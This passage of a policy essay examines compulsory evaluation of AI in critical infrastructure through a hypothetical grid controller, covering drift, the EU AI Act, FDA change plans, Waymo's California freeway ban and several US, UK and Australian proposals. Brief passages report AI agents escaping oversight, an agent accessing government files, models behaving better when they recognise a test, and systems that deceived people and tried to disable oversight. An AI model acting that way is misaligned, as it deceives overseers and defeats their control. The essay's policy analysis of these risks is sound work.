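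This supports the idea that checks before sale catch faults but doesn't prove it, because a company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch quickly. Their devices may also be more widely used, which gives more people a chance to notice a fault. A later estimate for much the same group of devices shows a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls, and is consistent with no link. The US health department said it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

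Drug trials show more clearly what approval has caught. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in mid-stage trials. Larger trials then showed that 14 did not work, one was unsafe and seven were both ineffective and unsafe. Without compulsory trials, companies could have sold some of them based on the earlier results. The FDA picked the cases, so they don't show how often this happens, and it has an obvious interest in the conclusion. But they do show that well-informed people can misjudge a product before it is properly tested, and a grid operator impressed by a vendor's demonstration could make the same mistake.

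Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require tests on new patients, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring approvals work well for a scanner that examines thousands of patients a year. But a grid controller might be called on to act only once or twice before a three-year approval expires, so the operator would have to renew the approval mostly on other evidence, such as breaker timings and comparisons between the simulator and the grid.

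### The same controller on a different grid

Approval describes a system at one moment. Even AI tools with strong evidence before approval "frequently" do worse in varied clinical settings, according to a review that Healthcare Brew cites. A tool can also get worse over time without any change to its software, because the conditions in which it is used change. Engineers call this gradual distribution shift "drift".

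Suppose the grid controller fails once in 100,000 demands in ordinary conditions but once in 1,000 at midday on sunny days, when rooftop panels supply much of the power. At approval, 5% of demands come on sunny middays. The overall failure rate is:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006

That is about one failure in 17,000 demands, comfortably within the limit of one in 10,000. Five years later, households have installed many more panels, the grid is weaker at midday, and 20% of demands come then:

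0.80 × 0.00001 + 0.20 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0002

The controller now fails about once in 4,800 demands, twice the permitted rate, although nobody has changed its code. It exceeded the limit when sunny middays made up about 9% of demands.

The system is needed less than once a year, so the operator can't detect this by counting failures and has to monitor the conditions instead. It could record how often sunny weather coincides with a shortage of spinning machines on the grid, update the simulator with those figures each year, and ask for a new evaluation before the estimated failure rate reaches the limit.

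### When an altered system needs a new assessment

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose.

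The definition covers only changes to the AI system, so the growth of solar power in the example would not count. The provider would have to detect the effects of that growth through the monitoring that the Act requires after sale. The Act's preamble calls for a new assessment when a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance, but the definition in Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". A provider could therefore test a change, decide that compliance is unaffected and skip the new assessment. For infrastructure, the provider makes that decision itself, at least until an authority asks about it.

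*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) asks when an altered system is still the one that was assessed. In one example, an AI tool sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the tool every night for about a month. The provider also adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays the same, so the provider insists that this is still the approved tool. Doctors notice that the explanations have become useless and want a full reassessment.

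Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if its purpose, its requirements, and how well it meets them overall stay the same. The emergency tool fails this test unless the provider had planned for the changes, because its requirements have changed and its performance has probably slipped. The grid controller in the drift example would also fail, because its performance has dropped. Ferrario's test therefore suits infrastructure better than the Act's definition, which covers only changes to the system itself.

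Ferrario's test needs two adjustments before a regulator could use it. Taken literally, it would classify even a controller that improves as a new system, so the regulator should set a minimum for each requirement instead of requiring equal performance. The test also combines all the requirements into one score, so a faster response could hide a rise in needless disconnections. The regulator should keep separate limits on the controller's failed demands and false alarms. Ferrario presents the test as a way of thinking about audits, not as a procedure that has been tried.

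### Planning changes in advance

Manufacturers of AI medical devices can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device. TechTarget reports that the FDA finalised non-binding guidance at the end of 2024 to simplify approval of AI devices. The guidance explains how to write a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts. The first lists the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, including the results an update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, but other significant changes still need a new application.

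The AI Act similarly does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in the initial assessment. But an FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan, while the provider of an infrastructure system in the EU approves its own.

A plan for the grid controller might let the vendor retrain the network every spring on new solar panel records, provided that its size, inputs and outputs stay the same. An independent team would then test it on 30,000 disturbances that the vendor has never seen. The plan also needs to limit repeated attempts. If each retrained version fails on average once in 10,000 demands, each has a 5% chance of completing the tests without a failure, and a vendor that tries ten versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes. If the plan allows two attempts, each should require about 37,000 tests without a failure to keep the overall chance of passing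 by luck at 5%.

Different updates call for different amounts of work:

| Change | Substantial modification under the AI Act? | What evaluators should repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New layout for the control-room display | Probably not | The drill in which staff have to notice a wrong disconnection |
| Security patch | Probably not, if decisions and timing stay the same | Recorded inputs, with response times measured on real hardware |
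| New records of panels and breakers | No, if planned | Comparison with meter readings and a few site visits |
| Yearly retraining | No, if planned; otherwise probably yes | All simulated tests, the adversarial search and the worst cases on real hardware |
| Backup threshold raised from 47.95 to 48.15 hertz | Probably yes, if unplanned | The proof and the count of needless fallbacks |
| Approval extended from losses of 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts | Yes, because the conditions of use change | The whole safety case |
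| Same software on a neighbouring grid | Unclear | Everything that depends on the grid |

The last row is unclear because, as Ferrario points out, the Act has no rule for when two copies of a system count as the same. The gap would also matter after an accident in one country, because authorities elsewhere would have to decide whether the fault in the controller also affected their own slightly different versions.

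Companies object that repeated approval discourages updates, especially security patches. An operator that has to wait six months for permission to install a patch will leave a known weakness open to attackers. But simulated tests cost little, so the vendor can run all of them after any change to the code or the network. People then need to re-examine only the safety-case claims that the change affects. The operator could install an urgent patch first under a temporary approval, with the conventional relays in control until the tests finish.

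The EU exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, so the provider of an exempt controller has a reason to describe every update as minor, or to avoid making useful ones.

### California's restriction on Waymo

Carmakers in the US certify their own cars and do not need federal approval before selling them. The road safety agency, NHTSA, oversees recalls when defects appear. California also requires a permit for driverless cars, and in November 2026 it tightened Waymo's permit.

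Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes six occasions in April when the company's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. It began returning to freeways nine days later.

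The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated".

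The DMV disagreed, and on 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the bar applies to the permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing. It will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter reports that Waymo must prove the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

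California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 areas. Two recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for that problem and had stopped its cars from using freeways.

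The DMV restricted only the part of the service that had gone wrong. City rides continued, which is reasonable given Waymo's low rate of injury crashes there. Because the first fix had failed to stop the incursions, the state also asked for evidence that the next one works. A regulator could write similar steps into the grid controller's approval, such as barring it from acting on sunny middays while the conventional relays take over.

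California had two dozen warnings, none involving a reported injury, but there might be no warning before the first time the controller fails when needed, and that failure could mean a national blackout. A regulator that wants to tighten conditions in time has to decide beforehand which smaller signs count as warnings, such as a breaker that opens late, a district with out-of-date solar records or a power station failure that the simulator predicted badly.

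## Should evaluation be compulsory?

California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways because the company already needed a state permit to run them. No federal AI law in the United States requires a permit for the load-disconnecting controller, so a regulator would have no permit to restrict. Legislators in several countries are debating whether to make evaluation compulsory, but most of them are thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Only some of their arguments also apply to AI in infrastructure.

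### The case for a mandate

The vendor and the grid operator choose the controller, but neither would pay the full cost of a failure, and the people who would lose power have no say in the choice. CEOE, Spain's main employers' federation, estimated that the 2025 blackout cost the country about €1.6 billion. Suppose a similar blackout would cost the operator itself €50 million, and that a €1 million evaluation would cut the chance of one by a percentage point. The evaluation is worth €16 million to the country but only €500,000 to the operator, so an operator that considers only its own costs will skip it.

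Microsoft, which would itself face new rules, makes a similar argument about frontier models. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calling for governance that stops AI risks from "being externalized", or left for outsiders to bear. Brad Smith, the company's president, adds that the industry has built a system that "no one within it controls or feels fully accountable to address". He blames competition without rules. Grid operators are usually monopolies, so this part of the argument fits them less well. But their customers can't switch to a safer grid, so operators lose little business after a blackout.

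On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations, including the advocacy group ARI, and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits of advanced models (ARI, 2026). They welcomed the companies' recent promises of openness but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In November, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view. The committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public testers disagree about safety.

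The coalition's main evidence is a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight. They show that voluntary testing missed dangerous behaviour, but not that compulsory testing would have caught it. Anthropic's audits did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 would behave in the British test, and making the same audits compulsory would not have changed that. A mandate helps more when a company skips a test or hides the result.

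Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release "at the true frontier", with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the agency he wants to the one that approves American medicines, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Support from a company that would have to comply is unusual, though a company of Microsoft's size can afford rules that would burden its rivals. Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, to protect smaller developers, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026).

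The new plan bears on infrastructure only through its proposal for an external brake that can pause, isolate or shut down high-consequence systems. This is a broader version of a 2023 Microsoft proposal, reported by GeekWire, for compulsory "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, which was separate from licences for powerful models. If the brake activated at the wrong moment on the load-disconnecting controller, it would itself cause a failed demand, and the conventional relays would have to take over at once. An evaluator would therefore need to test the brake along with the controller.

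### What legislators have proposed

The main live proposals all concern frontier models. They differ most in what would happen if a model did badly in its tests:

| Proposal | If the tests go badly | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (US) | The developer gets a report and may still release the model | Introduced in September 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
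| Senate talks on a duty of care (US) | The government could block the release, and the company could go to court | Stalled by late September 2026 |
| Senator Cantwell's framework (US) | Penalties undecided | Principles published in October 2026; no legislative text |
| Voluntary testing framework (US) | No legal consequence | Complete since August 2026 |
| AI Standards legislation (Australia) | Unclear | Not passed as of November 2026 |
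| Microsoft's plan (US) | The government could halt the release | Proposal to Congress, December 2026 |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so nobody would have to act on the test results. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office would also require developers to join an evaluation programme.

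Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, and notes that it provides no new funding. The lack of funding is the more immediate problem, because a department without enough testers would have to test superficially or keep developers waiting.

The bill mentions critical infrastructure only as something that a dangerous model might threaten. The controller would fall far below the bill's threshold for computing power. Training a network of 100,000 parameters on a billion examples takes roughly 6 × 100,000 × 1 billion operations, or 6 × 10¹⁴, and the threshold is about 170 billion times higher. Computing power is the wrong measure for infrastructure because a small model that controls enough circuit breakers can black out a country.

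In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to such calls by saying that Congress should not "smother American innovation". President Trump dismissed warnings about AI taking over the world as a hoax.

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which the coalition opposes if the federal rules are weaker. The commerce secretary might also gain power to request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring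 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

One dispute in these talks was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". Maria Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, would use both. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her plan, in which NIST sets standards, government and outside testers examine models continuously, and independent auditors confirm compliance. An aide suggested that government experts test whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons, and that outside testers check for agents that deceive their operators. By the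 same logic, grid engineers should test grid controllers, but Cantwell's section on infrastructure is about defending it against AI-powered cyberattacks.

The voluntary American framework, which followed an executive order in June, tests whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September, six leading AI companies also agreed to voluntary safety standards labelled "morally binding".

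Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that Australia's proposal would require frontier companies to accept independent evaluation and tell the government quickly about incidents. Australian officials point to an OpenAI agent that accessed government files linked to an old health-insurance portal. That case involved an important public computer system, but the agent was an intruder rather than part of that system. Testing the portal's software under an infrastructure rule might have found the weakness that let the agent in, but it would have revealed nothing about the agent.

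All six proposals could therefore succeed without anyone having to examine the controller. Supporters of evaluation in infrastructure have to look to laws such as the EU's AI Act or to each sector's regulators.

### What compliance would cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of the law's duties for high-risk systems. Its consultants divided the duties into tasks, estimated the hours each would take, and multiplied these by typical wages. For an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost, including about €11,000 for accuracy and robustness. The Commission's own estimate was €6,000 to €7,000, partly because it assumed that companies already do some of this work. It added €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. A company with no quality management system would also need €193,000 to €330,000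 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to run it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that it would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. The original study's researchers objected that their 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had been doing none of the required work.

Both sides were estimating the cost for average software. For the controller, €11,000 might pay an engineer for a month or two, which is far too little for an adversarial search, tests on real breakers and drills for every shift. The invented figure of €1 million would pay about eight engineers for a year and is probably closer to the real cost.

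A €1 million evaluation would cost a national grid with 20 million customers five cents per customer. A water company with 5,000 customers would have to charge each of them €200 for an evaluation of the same size. If 50 such companies bought the same system and shared the €1 million, and each spent another €30,000 on checks at its own plant, the cost would fall to €10 per customer. A mandate should therefore let operators reuse general evidence about a product and repeat only the tests that depend on the site. Otherwise, small utilities might avoid useful AI, or buy it and describe it as something else to escape the mandate.

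### The danger of keeping old equipment

Delay can cause injuries as well as financial losses. If regulators had required hundreds of millions of test miles before letting Waymo carry passengers, human drivers would have made those trips and, by Waymo's count, would have had hundreds more injury crashes.

Whether reviewing the controller prevents more collapses than it causes depends on how often the old relays fail. Suppose they fail to save the grid in one demand in 100, a good controller fails in one in 10,000, and there is a demand every two years. A two-year review keeps the relays in use for longer, which adds about a 1% chance of a collapse that a good controller would have prevented. But suppose some controllers have a serious flaw and fail in one demand in five. Over 15 years, such a controller would fail to prevent about 1.5 collapses, compared with fewer than 0.1 for the relays.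 The review therefore prevents more collapses than it causes if more than about 0.7% of controllers have such a flaw and the review catches all of them.

If the relays fail on one demand in ten, the delay does ten times as much harm and the review prevents less, because rejecting a flawed controller means keeping bad relays. The break-even share of flawed controllers rises to about 12%. Nobody knows the actual share, but an operator can estimate how well its relays perform. A regulator should ask for that estimate, because an application that describes only the new system's risks makes the old one look safe.

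The regulator can also shorten the wait by setting itself a deadline and by letting the controller make decisions without carrying them out while the review continues. Where existing equipment is close to failure, temporarily approving the controller with limited authority may be safer than waiting for a perfect review. None of these measures helps if the regulator has no staff, so an unfunded mandate can make a grid less safe.

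### Immature tests and false assurance

Mills points out that neither the EU nor Australia has specified which methods would satisfy its requirements for testing frontier models, and that such models can behave better when they recognise a test. A company could spend heavily on an evaluation and learn little about how its model behaves in use. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to oppose compulsory testing, because a bad result would still be informative.

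The objection is much weaker for the controller, because it is a fixed network that engineers can test by familiar methods. The main gap is still the lack of evidence from a real collapse, and a mandate could require the vendor to disclose this.

A certificate can also make people careless. If the controller passes and the operator therefore removes the relays that back it up, the evaluation has made the grid more dangerous. The same could happen if engineers stop questioning the controller because the regulator has approved it. This risk depends partly on the certificate's wording. "Approved for this grid, with the relays in place, until 2029" gives the operator less excuse to remove them than "certified safe".

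### Losing access to foreign technology

In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his view that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials fear that the UK AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created.

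Britain has limited leverage. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the parliamentary committee accepts that they are outside British jurisdiction. A company that gives the institute early access as a favour can stop. But this also supports the committee's complaint about voluntary access. If the government avoids making rules because companies might withdraw access, those companies already have a good deal of influence over British policy.

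Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The government seems to want such a power. According to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), it proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A reserve power may worry companies less than a duty that applies to every release, but it protects the public only if ministers are willing to use it.

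A government is in a stronger position to require evaluation of AI for infrastructure than of chatbots. An AI company can withhold a chatbot from British users and still sell it everywhere else, but a vendor that wants to sell a controller to the British grid has to install it on British equipment, and the operator can refuse to switch it on. Foreign aircraft makers accept approval on similar terms. A vendor could still decide that a small country's market isn't worth the paperwork. Microsoft has suggested that governments recognise one another's assessments where the methods are equivalent. This would help, although local grid conditions, such as solar panels and slow breakers, would still need a local check.

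### Existing rules and liability

Some opponents of a new mandate think infrastructure already has enough rules. The opinion article *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act* (Sheeran, 2026) contends that regulated industries are outpacing the Act on responsible AI. That is plausible for nuclear power and aviation, where regulators can refuse permission and have begun to work out what evidence they want about AI. A second approval from an AI agency would add cost and might produce conflicting instructions.

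The argument for relying on existing rules is less convincing for power grids, where an operator can usually follow every rule without showing anyone how a learned controller behaves. Legislators can leave evaluation to any authority that can already demand this evidence and keep the system switched off until it arrives. Where no authority has that power, they can give it to the sector regulator instead of creating a new agency.

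Liability is another alternative. Hawley wants to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test without being told how, and it can choose better methods as they appear. But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A vendor with €50 million in assets could pay about 3% of the damage from a €1.6 billion blackout before it went bankrupt. Its owners would gain from a risky sale and leave most of the loss to others.

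Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to pay claims and give an insurer a reason to examine the controller. But the insurer would have as little evidence as the regulator, so it couldn't price a failure that may happen once in 20,000 years. Liability works best for frequent, moderate harms, such as needless disconnections, and worst for the rare collapse that the controller is meant to prevent.

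### From trust to verification

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a middle course between voluntary promises and government approval, under the motto "trust but verify". California adopted a version of it for frontier developers in a law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting such laws into practice, explains that under this approach companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about the risks and how well the safeguards work.

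AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to address both risks by giving legislators evidence for better rules later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step, and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to the companies concerned, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, now at OpenAI. The moves don't make their earlier work wrong, but they show how few people are available to staff both sides of a verification system.

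Under this approach, the controller's vendor would have to do much more than publish a policy. It would hand over the exact software version, all the test results, including failures, and the simulator that produced them. It would also let an outsider repeat the tests and add new ones. For the parts it claims to have proved, it would supply the specification, the assumptions and a proof that a separate program can check.

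Critics can fairly reply that this only shifts the regulator's trust from the vendor to a specification that may not cover excess voltage, a verifier that may contain bugs, and an assessor who may want repeat business. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* raises a further doubt about frontier models. The California report describes AI systems that strategically deceived people and tried to disable oversight, so outside evaluation may not reveal how safe such systems are.

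Shifting trust from the vendor to an assessor is still worthwhile if the assessor is easier to check or fails for different reasons. Suppose ten controllers in every hundred have a serious fault that the vendor missed or concealed, and an assessor finds 70% of such faults. Three faulty controllers get through. If half of the faults are invisible in the vendor's simulator and the assessor uses the same simulator, the assessor misses all five of those and 30% of the other five, so between six and seven get through. The assessor would catch few extra faults by repeating the vendor's runs more carefully, and many more by building a second simulator or measuring the real breakers.

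Machine-checked proofs also let people rely on a specification that control-room staff can read, instead of on the vendor's word. But some assumptions must always be taken on trust, and a regulator should record them so that the next testing budget is spent on checking them.

A mandate can also require more evaluations than qualified assessors can carry out. If operators submit 200 systems a year and the country has five competent teams that can each examine four, only 20 will be properly examined. The other 180 will wait or receive a superficial check that is recorded in the same way as a full one. Legislators could start with the few systems that can cut off supply to many people without a human decision, and extend the requirement as more assessors qualify.
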